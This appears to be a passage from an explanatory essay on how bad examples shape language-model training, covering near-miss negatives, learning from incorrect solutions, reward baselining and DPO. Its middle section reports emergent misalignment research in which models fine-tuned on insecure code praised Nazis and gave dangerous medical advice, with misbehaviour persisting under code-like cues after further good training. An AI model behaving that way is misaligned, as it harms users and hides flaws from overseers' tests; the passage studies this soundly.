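Some bad examples are more informative than others. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) studied multiple-choice questions with a model that scores answers by a ratio of likelihoods, which let them control how many wrong answers it learned from. During a critical phase of training, it improved much more per example than a model trained only on right answers. Plausible wrong answers had more influence than obviously wrong ones. Training on right answers alone barely reduced the likelihood of plausible mistakes, presumably because they closely resemble right answers. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on this by training a separate model to write wrong solutions with convincing reasoning.

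This seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues' advice to avoid pairs of similar responses. But a model can shift probability to an unlisted answer only if it writes freely rather than picking from a fixed list. Near misses may therefore be excellent for teaching a model, including a reward model, to recognize harm, but riskier for training a policy with DPO.

A wrong response can also contain a lot that is worth learning. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025), researchers fine-tuned one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate 19,000 solutions with correct final answers, and another to imitate 19,000 solutions to the same problems with incorrect ones. Training on the incorrect solutions still produced large gains, only 5 to 10% smaller than those from the correct solutions, because the incorrect solutions contained useful habits such as checking one's work and trying another approach.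 A loss that suppresses an entire response because of one bad step also suppresses the good steps. This resembles negativity dominance, in which one bad part spoils the whole, but it happens because the label applies to the whole response.

### Large effects and human-like bias

Bad examples have their most dramatic effect when a model is trained to imitate them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarizes work in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. Few good examples seem to be needed to reverse it on ordinary questions. When Dubiński and colleagues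 mixed one harmless conversation with every nine examples of insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. But the rate was 25.0% when they asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the insecure code, and still 22.3% when only a fifth of the data was insecure code. Some models that passed the usual tests misbehaved in response to such cues even after training on 10,000 further examples of good behavior, so the good examples had partly hidden the problem instead of removing it.

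These results don't show that bad examples affect models more than equally strong good ones. The models were well-behaved to begin with, which left much less room for secure code to improve them than for insecure code to make them worse. A fair comparison would also start from a badly behaved model and measure how far a narrow set of good examples improves it. The mixing experiment offers some evidence in each direction, since a small share of good examples changed most answers, but a small share of bad ones still had some lasting effect.

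Bad examples can also count for more because they are rare, without any bias against them. Many reinforcement learning algorithms subtract the average reward before each update. Suppose a model receives +1 for a good response and −1 for a bad one, and 90% of its responses are good. The average is 0.8, so each good response counts as +0.2 and each bad one as −1.8, nine times as much. If only 10% are good, the average is −0.8 and each good response counts nine times as much as a bad one. In both cases, good and bad responses have equal total weight. This resembles Skowronski and Carlston's account of negativity bias, in which rare behavior carries the most information.

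Unlike human negativity bias, which is a reaction to what is bad about something, these losses depend only on labels, probabilities and weights. If a developer swapped the labels in a DPO dataset so that the harmful response in every pair was marked as preferred, the same formula would suppress the harmless responses just as strongly.
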